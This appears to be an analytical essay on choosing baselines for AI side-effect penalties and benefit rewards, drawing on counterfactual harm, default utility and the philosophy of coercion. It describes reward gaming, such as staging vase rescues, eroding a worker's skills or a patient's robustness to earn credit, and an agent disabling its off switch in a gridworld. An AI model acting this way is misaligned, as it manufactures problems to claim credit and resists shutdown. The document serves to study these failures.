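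The disagreement is partly about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues hold that it should be a safe policy, while Krakovna and colleagues hold that it should be what happens by default, however bad, so that the agent is not penalised for outcomes it did not cause. Both positions make sense for a penalty, but neither settles which baseline a benefit reward should use. A safe baseline would give the driver credit only for driving better than an acceptable standard, whereas a baseline of doing nothing would give it credit for preventing a crash at every bend. If the comparison restarts at each step, the do-nothing baseline also rewards the driver for choosing dangerous roads, because a route with more bends offers more crashes to prevent than a straight one to the same town.

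Rollouts don't fully solve the driver's problem, because they assume that the agent acts once and then never again. A driver who steers through one bend and then lets go of the wheel still crashes. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The projection includes the jump but not the landing, so a safe jump looks like a fall. They suggest projecting the agent's actual policy forward instead of assuming inaction.

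This change seems sensible for a penalty, but for a benefit reward it could bring back the staged rescue. Suppose the agent's policy is to put the vase on the belt and then lift it off. A projection of that policy from the moment the vase is on the belt includes the rescue, so the vase survives and the agent loses no reward for endangering it. If the comparison for the next move still assumes inaction, the agent earns 10 for the rescue, as before.

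### The open door

Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which a good agent would offset, although offsetting looked like a plain fault in the vase task. An agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent should close the door, which undoes its earlier action.

A stepwise baseline with rollouts gives the agent no reason to close the door. The agent incurs a penalty when it opens the door, because the projection shows the vase breaking, and closing the door afterwards doesn't remove that penalty. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase has become the default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. An inaction baseline, in which the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, keeps penalizing the agent until it closes the door.

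Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline, even though it caused the offsetting in the conveyor-belt task. They argue that the cases differ in whether the effect is part of the goal. Saving the vase was the goal of the conveyor-belt task, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the store. They propose building this distinction into the task reward. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt, it loses the later rewards by putting the vase back.

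Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, the states after a task is complete can have side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them. Second, many tasks have no finishing point and give reward along the way. Third, an agent that still receives reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. The second objection matters most for an AI assistant, since helping someone with their work rarely ends in a state that a designer could mark as complete. A problem similar to the third appeared in another gridworld task, where an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode early. With the inaction baseline, penalties that counted only lost options led the agent to disable the switch, while penalties that also counted gained options mostly did not.

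Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers need a new baseline that permits useful offsetting but prevents harmful offsetting. They suggest that drawing a causal graph of the task might make this possible. The agent could then undo any effects except those that follow from reaching the goal. The proposal requires a causal graph of the agent's surroundings, and so far it covers only tasks with a definite goal. Path-specific objectives use a similar idea, rewarding an agent only for effects along approved causal paths.

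How long ago a change happened may also matter. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) argue that undoing a recent change is often harmless or useful, as with the door, while undoing an old one can do serious damage because people have made decisions that depend on it. They consider a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window and compares its plan with doing nothing during that window. Offsetting is then possible within the window but not beyond it, and the penalty does not cover harm that arrives later.

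A benefit reward handles the door better than a penalty does. In the rollout version of the vase example, opening the door would reduce the agent's reward by 10, and closing it would restore the 10. The stepwise penalty never restores any reward. If it penalizes every deviation, it may even penalize closing the door, since that saves a vase that would by then have broken by default. But the rule that rewards repair also rewards staged rescues, and it is safe only when the earlier penalty for causing the danger was large enough.

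### Comparisons that start afresh

The compromise with a limited window has a further complication if the agent makes a new plan, with a new comparison, at each step. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for the time it takes to close the door and 5 points as a penalty for a broken vase. At home, it compares its plan with staying in and doing nothing, and the best plan includes closing the door. Once outside, it plans again. The door is now open at the start of the new comparison, so the vase breaks if the agent does nothing. The agent is no longer penalized for the broken vase, and closing the door would only lose it 1 point, so it leaves the door open.

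This is time inconsistency. The agent's ranking of the same two actions changes between making the plan and carrying it out, although it has learned nothing new. An agent that predicted the change would give up as much as 5 at home to control its later choice with a spring that pulls the door shut, even though it could do the job itself for 1.

This conflict arises when the baseline's starting point moves. It can affect both the starting-state and inaction baselines if, for example, someone restarts the agent halfway through a job and treats the restart as the new starting point. If the starting point is fixed, the inaction baseline avoids the conflict because the agent makes the same comparison at home and outside. A stepwise penalty also avoids it if the penalty works as an ordinary reward for each move. The agent is then penalised for the vase when it opens the door and never plans to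 close it, which is bad behaviour but consistent.

Under a benefit reward, a moving start also lets the agent create a problem in one period and earn reward for fixing it in the next. Suppose a company scores its assistant each month against what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing since the first of that month. On the last day, the assistant puts the vase on the belt. The vase is still intact when the company scores the month, so the score doesn't fall. In the next month's comparison world the vase breaks, so the assistant earns 10 by taking it off the belt. An assistant that cared only about the current month would have no reason to do this, but one trained on the total over many months would. A rollout at the end of each month would remove the gain by subtracting 10 from that month's score for the vase on the belt.

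### Chance

The gridworlds above contain no randomness, so only one thing would have happened otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues consider a room where there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and knocks over a vase. They want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases, and to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. A baseline that averages over the possibilities doesn't achieve this. If an intact vase is worth 10 and a broken one 0, the baseline is worth 9. When the person knocks over the vase, an idle agent is penalized 9 for something it did not do, which gives it a reason to interfere with the person. Under a benefit reward, the same idle agent would receive 1 whenever the vase survived.

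They would prefer to compare what happened with what would have happened given the same luck. A simulator can do that by reusing its random numbers, but they don't know how anyone could do it outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues instead suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, which averages out disturbances unrelated to the agent. In a world where small disturbances grow, as they do in the weather, a single alternative history soon differs from the real one in many ways, whatever the agent does. If the agent is penalized for all those differences, its best option may be to do nothing.

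The two proposals measure different things. Matching the luck gives the correct answer for one person on one occasion, if anyone can work it out. Averaging, as in a trial with a control group, can show that an assistant helps people overall without showing whom it helped. If a benefit reward uses the average comparison, luck adds noise to the score but does not favour any action, provided the agent cannot influence the probabilities in the comparison world.

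### What counts as doing nothing

The stepwise baseline remained in use after these objections. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers studying the side effects of language-model agents, which can send emails and edit files, have mostly tested finished systems instead of changing how they train them.

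*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is an exception to the focus on testing, because its method operates while the agent is running. Several overseers, such as smaller models, score each proposed action and a designated baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The method then penalises the proposed action by how far its scores differ from the baseline's. Because it compares actions available now, it detects delayed harm only if the overseers' scores account for later effects.

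Penalties that depend on the agent's own abilities have another gap. The agent may be able to build a second agent whose actions the penalty does not count, as Naiff and Goel discuss.

Some researchers take "doing nothing" to mean that nobody ever switched the agent on, and others that the agent is present but takes no action. Lindner and colleagues note that these can differ, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. The difference is large when people rely on the agent. The worker whose skills had slipped would have produced 10 units a day if no one had ever deployed the assistant, but produces 6 if the deployed assistant stops responding one morning. A designer who implements "do nothing" as an empty reply, and applies it to the latest step, gets a baseline of 6.

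Two recent proposals define the default in advance. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an action such as a payment or a database write has side effects if its consequences differ from those of a null action, which a contract can specify. Both actions start from the current state, so the default includes any danger the agent has already created. Marklund and colleagues use the world in which nobody deploys the agent as their baseline. They measure how serious a loss is against a second reference point, the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want, which is usually far worse. By this measure, a robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world only slightly below the baseline. The baseline starts when the agent becomes available, so an agent that endangers a vase and then saves it cannot use the danger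 it created as the new default, unless someone resets the comparison.

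## Two treatments with equal cure rates: counterfactual harm and benefit

Philosophers who define benefit and harm to a person have to choose a baseline, much as designers do when they penalize an agent for disturbing its surroundings. According to Richens and colleagues, the most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an event benefits a person if they would have been worse off without it, and harms them if they would have been better off without it.

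On a probabilistic reading, by contrast, an act is good for someone if it raises their expected welfare, which is their average welfare over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a travel assistant advises a commuter to take the earlier train, which is usually more reliable. That morning it breaks down, while the later train runs normally. The advice was good for her on the probabilistic reading because it raised her expected welfare, but it harmed her on the counterfactual account because she would have been better off without it.

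Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, prefer the probabilistic reading for medicine. They count a treatment as harmful if patients' expected utility is lower than under standard care, which a randomised trial can establish. Richens and colleagues think this definition leaves out something doctors care about.

### One hundred patients

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80%.

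To work out who gains and who loses, Richens and colleagues describe patients by three hidden traits. Half of patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. The traits are independent, so robust patients are as likely as anyone else to have the allergy. The results for 100 patients are as follows.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
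|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and lives | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, and dies | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, and lives | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and dies | 20 | 10 |
| **Total survivors** | **80** | **80** |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has a gross benefit of 0.3 per patient and does no harm. Treatment 2 has a gross benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both have a net benefit of 0.3, which is the improvement in survival from 50% to 80%.

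An agent that earns the net benefit has no reason to prefer either treatment. An agent that earns the gross benefit chooses treatment 2, because it gets credit for 40 rescues instead of 30 and loses nothing for the 10 people it kills. It would even choose a treatment with a lower survival rate. Suppose a third treatment cures 70% of patients and kills 30%, again regardless of robustness. It rescues 35 of the 50 patients who would have died and kills 15 of the 50 who would have lived. The agent earns 0.35 for it, compared with 0.30 for treatment 1, although ten more patients die. Under the gross measure, any treatment of this kind that cures more than 60% earns more than treatment 1.

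A company could adopt such a measure unintentionally, for example by collecting success stories from users and estimating how each user would have fared without the product. Half of treatment 2's survivors would have died untreated, compared with three-eighths of treatment 1's, so treatment 2's successes look more impressive even though it kills some patients.

### Benefit, harm and the gap between them

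Let U(a) be a patient's welfare after action a, and U(ā) the welfare that the same patient would have had after the default action ā, which here is no treatment. Before anyone knows the outcome, the expected benefit and harm are

benefit = E[max(0, U(a) − U(ā))],

harm = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))],

where E is the average over everything that the doctor doesn't know about the patient. The maximum with zero keeps one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss.

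Richens and colleagues also define expected harm once the outcome is known. It is 0.5 for a patient who died after treatment 2, because there is an even chance that they were robust, and zero for a patient who died after treatment 1. Since 20% of patients die after treatment 2, its expected harm averaged over all outcomes is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as in the table.

Their first theorem connects these quantities to expected welfare:

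E[U(a)] − E[U(ā)] = benefit − harm.

For any one patient, at most one of the two maximums is above zero, and the first minus the second always equals U(a) − U(ā). Averaging over patients proves the theorem.

Moving harm to the other side shows what a reward for gross benefit does:

benefit = expected gain + harm.

The agent is rewarded for the expected gain and also for any harm it causes. If two actions lead to equal expected welfare, it always chooses the more harmful one. The cleaning robot needed repeated rounds to exploit a score that ignored losses, but here a single decision is enough.

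### Putting a price on harm

A maximiser of expected welfare is willing to increase harm whenever benefit rises by at least as much. To change that, Richens and colleagues propose the harm-penalised utility,

V = U − λ × harm.

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with λ = 0 is indifferent to harm, and one with a positive λ accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. Richens and colleagues call an agent with a negative λ "harm seeking". Rewarding gross benefit is equivalent to setting λ = −1, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the agent's choices.

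Treatment 1 scores 0.8 under this rule, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. If only treatment 2 is available, the agent compares it with leaving patients untreated, which scores 0.5. Once λ exceeds 3, the agent stops treating anyone. This protects the robust patients but denies treatment to those who need it, and survival stays at 50% when treatment would raise it to 80%.

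Richens and colleagues applied the rule to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model of its effects that other researchers had estimated from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the maximum effect, lowering the dose slightly could remove 90% of the expected harm while reducing the effect by 2%.

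The harm penalty also differs from ordinary caution. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however strong the penalty. It resizes or cancels the investment instead, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, and it makes the trade if λ is above about 12.

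Richens and colleagues prove that no objective based only on actions and their outcomes can replace the counterfactual comparison in every setting. Under mild assumptions, the world can always change so that the best policy under such an objective does needless harm. Harm is needless if another action would do less harm with at least as good an expected result. The proof also covers a reward for net benefit over a fixed comparison, because that reward ranks actions exactly as expected welfare does. The harm-penalised utility avoids the problem, but the agent can calculate it only with a correct causal model of its surroundings.

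### What a trial cannot show

A trial of both treatments would find 80% survival in each treated group and 50% among untreated patients. It would not reveal that treatment 2 killed 10 people who would otherwise have lived, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) studies decision rules that depend on what each patient's other outcome would have been, and names the inability to observe both outcomes as the main limitation of such rules.

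The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that robustness and the allergy are independent. If only patients who would have died anyway had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If only robust patients had it, the harm would be 0.2. The gross benefit would rise with the harm, from 0.3 to 0.5, so the net benefit would stay at 0.3.

When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the largest harm consistent with the data. For a treatment with two possible outcomes, this is the smaller of the survival rate without treatment and the death rate with it. This approach is safe, but in this example it gives 0.2 for both treatments, so it no longer distinguishes them. Telling them apart requires knowing how they work, in particular that treatment 1 has no effect on the disease when it fails.

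Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) report in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that we cannot infer from an AI's behaviour alone how much harm it estimates that it causes.

### When the comparison moves

Sawant and Stensrud's main objection concerns choices among more than two treatments. They made up three ways of managing latent tuberculosis and scored the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

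| Management | Outcomes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | One-sixth die (1), five-sixths still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop highly resistant tuberculosis (2), half are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths develop less resistant tuberculosis (3), one-sixth are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A clinic that changed its standard treatment whenever it expected to benefit at least as many patients as it harmed could switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment.

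The circle arises because the rule counts patients but ignores how much each gains or loses, and because each new treatment becomes the next comparison. Richens and colleagues' version weighs gains and losses by size. With a λ of zero or more, an agent switches only if the expected gain exceeds λ times the harm, so every switch raises the average score and no circle can form. Rewarding gross benefit does not prevent circles. If a patient's outcomes under the three options are independent, a clinic rewarded for the gross benefit over its previous standard would collect about 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 points per patient for the three switches, while the average score stayed at 3.5.

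A more serious gap concerns the patient's own condition. Richens and colleagues define the context, such as a patient's medical history, as something the action can't influence, so it is the same in the actual world and the comparison world. This is reasonable for a single prescription, but it fails for a doctor or an assistant who sees the same person repeatedly, because the history at the second visit includes what happened at the first.

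In an appendix, Richens and colleagues extend the harm penalty to a series of treatments. At each step, the agent compares the reward for its chosen action with the reward that the default action would have brought from the patient's current state:

harm at step t = E[max(0, R(ā, sₜ) − R(a, sₜ))].

Here, s is the patient's state and R is the reward for that step. The comparison restarts at each step, like the stepwise baseline in the vase task, so the agent's earlier actions can lower the baseline.

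Suppose that at the first visit the agent can prescribe a drug that does not affect the patient's welfare that month but destroys natural robustness, so nobody who takes it would survive the disease untreated. The table shows the second visit, where the default action is to give no treatment.

| Patient's state | Treatment given | Survival | Survival if untreated | Gross benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
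| Robustness intact | 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Robustness intact | 2 | 80% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Robustness destroyed | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Robustness destroyed | 2 | 80% | 0% | 0.8 | 0 |

Destroying robustness doubles the credit for treatment 1, even though 20 more patients in every 100 die. It also makes treatment 2 appear harmless, because no one would have lived without it. Counting net benefit doesn't help, because with no harm to subtract, the net figures are also 0.6 and 0.8.

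The harm penalty can create a reason to weaken the patient. If only treatment 2 is available and λ is 1, the harm-penalised utility is 0.7 for patients who still have their robustness and 0.8 for those who have lost it. The first visit carries no penalty because the drug has not yet harmed anyone.

Fixing the comparison before the first visit removes this advantage. Half of the patients would have survived if the agent had done nothing at either visit, so the drug followed by treatment 2 still has a harm of 0.1. The drug followed by treatment 1 has a harm of 0.2, because 20 of the 50 robust patients die. The general definition permits a fixed comparison, since the default can be a whole policy, such as standard care throughout.

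### What should have happened instead

Richens and colleagues treat the choice of default as part of the question and don't offer a rule for making it. For example, a researcher who asks how effective a drug is must first decide whether to compare it with a placebo or with another drug. They give several examples in which the wording or the circumstances imply a default.

Suppose a doctor's guidelines require treatment 1, but the doctor gives no treatment and the patient dies. The natural default is treatment 1, which would have saved such a patient with probability 0.6, so the expected harm is 0.6. Now suppose a passing bystander gives no treatment, and the patient dies in the same way from the same causes. The bystander had no duty of care, so the natural default is no treatment and the harm is zero.

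Richens and colleagues use the default action to answer a standard objection to the counterfactual account, that it can't distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, Bob is worse off than he would have been with them, but it seems wrong to call this harm. If the default is to give no gift, Alice does no harm. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him.

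The choice of default also matters when an AI lets a problem arise in order to solve it, as the office technician did with the expiring certificate. The technician's silence counts as a harm only if the default is to renew certificates on time. A designer can therefore list the agent's duties in advance, but the list will include only those the designer thinks of. Using the agent's own plans as the default would be worse, because an agent that intended to do damage could then present holding back as help.

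### A default level of welfare

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern replace the default action with a default utility, a level of welfare that the person can reasonably expect. In their view, an act harms someone only if it causes an outcome that is below this level and worse than an alternative. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default is therefore a tip, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

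A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), adds numbers. Alice's restaurant bill is $100, a tip is worth its value in dollars divided by 100, and the customary tip of 20% sets the default at 0.2. The harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

where u is the utility of the actual outcome, u′ that of the alternative and d the default. If Alice has $30 and tips $1, the harm is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. If she has only $5, the best alternative is worth 0.05, so a $1 tip does a harm of 0.04 and a $5 tip does none. With $30 in her wallet, any tip of $20 or more is harmless. An agent that only minimises harm therefore stops at $20, while one that maximises the waiter's welfare gives all $30.

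Beckers and colleagues set the default at a full cure and compare each treatment with every alternative, including no treatment. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients, because 20% die and each of them had an 80% chance of being saved by treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those who would have died of the disease anyway.

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This objection is decisive against an agent that only minimises harm, but it has less force against the harm-penalised utility, which still favours treatment 2 over no treatment when λ is below 3. By the same arithmetic, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46% of patients under their definition, because that is the share who would die untreated but whom at least one treatment would have saved.

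Richens and colleagues reply that medicine doesn't usually describe harm this way. If a drug fails to save someone whom another drug would have saved, doctors call it less effective, not harmful. The stricter standard also compares the doctor with someone who knew every patient's hidden traits. This reply seems right for judging a real doctor, since no one could have known which patients had the allergy. Beckers and colleagues' standard is more useful for comparing policies, because it can count inaction as harmful.

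A default utility changes the incentive to lower the comparison. Beckers and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image of harm, so a gain counts only to the extent that it exceeds both the default and the alternative. The worker in the earlier example produced 10 units a day before the assistant arrived. If 10 is the default, the scores become:

| Way of assisting | Output with the assistant | Output after withdrawal | Score, withdrawal comparison | Score, withdrawal comparison with a default of 10 |
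|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Help that erodes skill | 14 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Help that teaches | 14 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

The assistant no longer gains by pushing the worker's unaided output below 10, and ordinary help ranks first. Teaching still ranks last, because the default keeps the comparison from falling below 10 but doesn't keep it from rising.

The floor holds only if the default stays where the designer set it. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient whose medication keeps them stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would restore them to 1 but might kill them. Suppose the risk of death is 10%. With full health as the default, the medication does an expected harm of 0.5 and the surgery 0.1. But they suggest that 0.5 is a reasonable default for a patient who has got used to the medication. The medication then does no harm, and the surgery does an expected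 harm of 0.05. This default respects the patient's reluctance to gamble, but it also means that an agent that gets people used to less could lower the standard by which others judge it.

The agent may also be able to limit its own alternatives. If Alice leaves all but $1 at home, a $1 tip is the most she can give at the table, and the harm falls from 0.19 to zero. A model that begins when she leaves home would include that decision and count the harm. As with the drug at the first visit, the result depends on when the comparison starts.

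Richens and colleagues raise another difficulty for default utilities. In their example, Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob. A thief then robs Bob, but would not have dared to if Bob had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's welfare after it. Alice's decision was also a cause of that low welfare, because giving Bob the clubs would have prevented the robbery. Under this definition, Alice therefore harmed Bob by not giving him the clubs. Using a default action avoids this result because the designer can specify separately what each person ought to have done.

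### When something else would have happened anyway

The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed to do without the concept. His two main reasons were the difficulty over failing to benefit and the problem of preemption. In an example of preemption, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would otherwise have killed him, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

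Beckers and colleagues solve this with a definition of causation that lets the analyst hold some actual facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If the analyst holds that fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Richens and colleagues reach similar results by counting only some of the causal paths from an act to its outcome. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. To find the direct harm, they hold fixed that Eve stole nothing and compare Alice's theft with a world in which Bob keeps his clubs.

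Excluding paths does not always give the right answer. Suppose a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby prevents a better thief from taking $2. Most people would say the first thief harmed Bob. Now suppose someone painlessly shoots a captive because nothing else can spare him from being tortured to death. Many would say this did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues show that the two cases have the same causal structure, and conclude that people are asking about direct harm in the first case and total harm in the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets modellers choose paths to get the verdict they want. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers who estimate treatment effects have to make the same choice.

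Beckers and colleagues' method also leaves room for disagreement. In one of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car, and its passenger is injured. The manufacturer says the only alternative was a worse crash, but the passenger says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. Their definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it makes clear that the two sides disagree about which options the car had.

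An AI rewarded for benefit can preempt someone else who would have helped. Suppose an assistant answers a question that a colleague would have answered equally well, and the answer is worth 10 to the person who asked. The total benefit, which counts every path, is zero because the colleague would have supplied the same answer. If we count only the direct path, with the colleague silent as she actually was, the benefit is 10. Counting only the direct path stops a thief from using another thief as an excuse, but it would also reward an assistant for getting in ahead of other helpers. Total benefit avoids this at first, but if nobody asks the colleague anything for a year and she forgets the answers, the total benefit of the assistant's next reply is also 10.

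## Threats and offers: when the comparison depends on what the helper would otherwise do

An agent that destroys a patient's natural robustness, or lets a worker's skills fade, has to do something to worsen the comparison, and an investigator could discover it. If the comparison is whatever the agent itself would otherwise have done, the agent only has to be disposed to do harm whenever it does not help. If it always helps, the harm never happens, but the agent still gets more credit than a harmless one.

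Philosophers have studied this problem as part of the theory of coercion, the use of force or threats to control what someone does. The standard example comes from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which influenced almost all later work on the subject by analytic philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of how the slave behaves. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs a certain service.

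Threats and offers both have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that". "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell them apart, we compare the outcome that the recipient likes less with a baseline, such as what normally happens. A customer who turns down a package holiday gets no holiday, which is normal, so the salesman made an offer. A passer-by who refuses a robber gets hurt, which is worse than normal, so the robber made a threat.

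The worse outcome for the slave is a beating. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Another beating leaves the slave no worse off than usual, so by the first reading the owner has made an offer. But morally nobody should beat him, or own him, so if the baseline is what ought to happen, the owner has made a threat.

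Suppose a beating lowers the slave's welfare by 10 units and performing the service lowers it by 3. If he performs the service, he is 7 units better off than on a usual day, but 3 units worse off than if the owner had left him alone. A crueller owner, whose beatings lower the slave's welfare by 20 units, would get credit for a 17-unit benefit from the same proposal. Nozick's owner has a history of beatings, but the calculation requires only that he would otherwise beat the slave tomorrow.

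### Choosing between what is usual and what is right

Nozick proposed that when the usual and moral baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, in which nobody beats him, so the proposal is a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, where the rule selects the usual baseline. A drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. We may suppose that morally the supplier should not sell him drugs at all. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the new demand is also a threat.

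If preferences settle the cases where the baselines differ, it is unclear why they should not settle every case. Michael Gorr argued that they should, but people would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, and an employer who fires them for not working does not seem to be coercing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a case that Gorr accepted as coercion, in which Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith proposes to change the habit for a fee. If the baseline were Smith's usual conduct, Smith would instead be selling Jones a benefit, and would have a reason to take up other habits that Jones dislikes.

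Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) defends a moralised baseline. In his view, a proposal is a threat if the proposer would leave a recipient who refuses worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. By this standard, the slave owner's proposal to withhold a beating in return for compliance is a threat even if the beatings are routine. A moralised baseline also distinguishes between proposals that carry the same penalty. Kiener's *Coercion* compares an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". Only the first proposal seems coercive.

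Wertheimer thought that the right baseline depends on the question, such as whether a contract is binding or whether someone is to blame. A course handout, *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), applies his tests to a man who will rescue a drowning swimmer only for $10,000. On the statistical test, this is an offer, because the swimmer would otherwise drown. On the moral test, it is a threat if the man has a duty to rescue the swimmer, because the swimmer should not have to pay. The third test is how the proposal seems to the recipient.

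### Deciding what is wrong before measuring it

Zimmerman objected that a moralised baseline presupposes the judgement it is meant to support. He was discussing an old dispute over whether workers who must accept bad jobs or starve are coerced. Nozick's later answer was that such a worker chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. To apply this answer, we must first decide whether the employers acted within their rights. But critics of the wage system wanted to use coercion as evidence that it was unjust. Zimmerman argued that if they have to establish the injustice first, nobody will care whether it is also called coercion.

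He also thought that the moralised account gives the wrong explanation. Coercion seems wrong because it undermines freedom, but the moralised account says that the slave owner does wrong because he puts a condition on something he already owed. Defenders of such accounts reply that pressure often invalidates consent only when it is wrongful. Kiener reports that opponents of moralised accounts often concede that their own accounts cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent. London (2019) points out a different problem with building rights into the definition. If a genuine offer is one that makes a person better off than a normative baseline and violates none of their rights, then it is true by definition that genuine offers cannot coerce.

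Zimmerman instead kept a morally neutral baseline but looked at how the recipient came to be in a bad position. He conceded that the slave owner makes a genuine offer, but called it coercive because the owner keeps the slave out of a feasible situation that the slave would much prefer. In another of his cases, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on a remote island, and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job that will keep him from starving. A second factory owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Both exploit the man, but Zimmerman held that only the kidnapper coerces him.

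Here a person creates the problem that he then offers to relieve. Suppose that starving is worth 0 to the man, the island job 4 and his old job on the mainland 10. A score measured from the beach credits the kidnapper with a benefit of 4, while one measured from before the kidnapping shows a loss of 6. An offer can also be coercive when the person making it did not cause the emergency. Zimmerman imagines someone who secretly removes the life jacket from a boat whose owner cannot swim. If the boat happens to capsize, and he then demands the owner's life savings for an easy rescue, his offer is coercive.

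Zimmerman's test works well for such cases because there is an earlier act to identify. It works less well for an agent that has not yet prevented anything but would do so if its offer were refused. To judge that case, it helps to know how much the disposition alone can be worth.

### What a threat is worth in a bargain

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which the parties can make threats. In the simplest case, two parties can share a fixed total T if they agree. If they don't, each gets a fallback, d₁ for the first party and d₂ for the second. Nash's solution gives each party its own fallback plus half of what agreement adds:

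first party's share = d₁ + (T − d₁ − d₂)/2 = T/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Each party therefore receives half of the total, plus half the difference between its own fallback and the other's. Suppose they are sharing 10 units and each would get 2 without an agreement. The difference is zero, so each receives 5. Now suppose the first party can threaten an action that would leave it with 0 and the second with −2.

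| Fallbacks, first and second party | Gain from agreeing | First party receives | Second party receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 and −2 | 12 | 6 | 4 |

Carrying out the threat would make the first party lose 2 units and the second party lose 4. Because the second party would lose more, making the threat raises the first party's share by half the difference, which is 1 unit. If the first party would instead lose 4 units and the second party 2, the threat would lower the first party's share to 4. Similarly, an act increases a benefit reward if it lowers the comparison by more than it lowers the real outcome.

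If the two parties agree, the first never carries out the threat. They still share the full 10 units, and the fallbacks affect only how they divide them. Someone who looked only at the outcome would see an uneven split but no destruction. If the second party could make an equally damaging threat in return, both fallbacks would fall to −4 and each party would again receive 5. The gain from agreeing would then be 18 units instead of 6, although agreement would still produce only 10.

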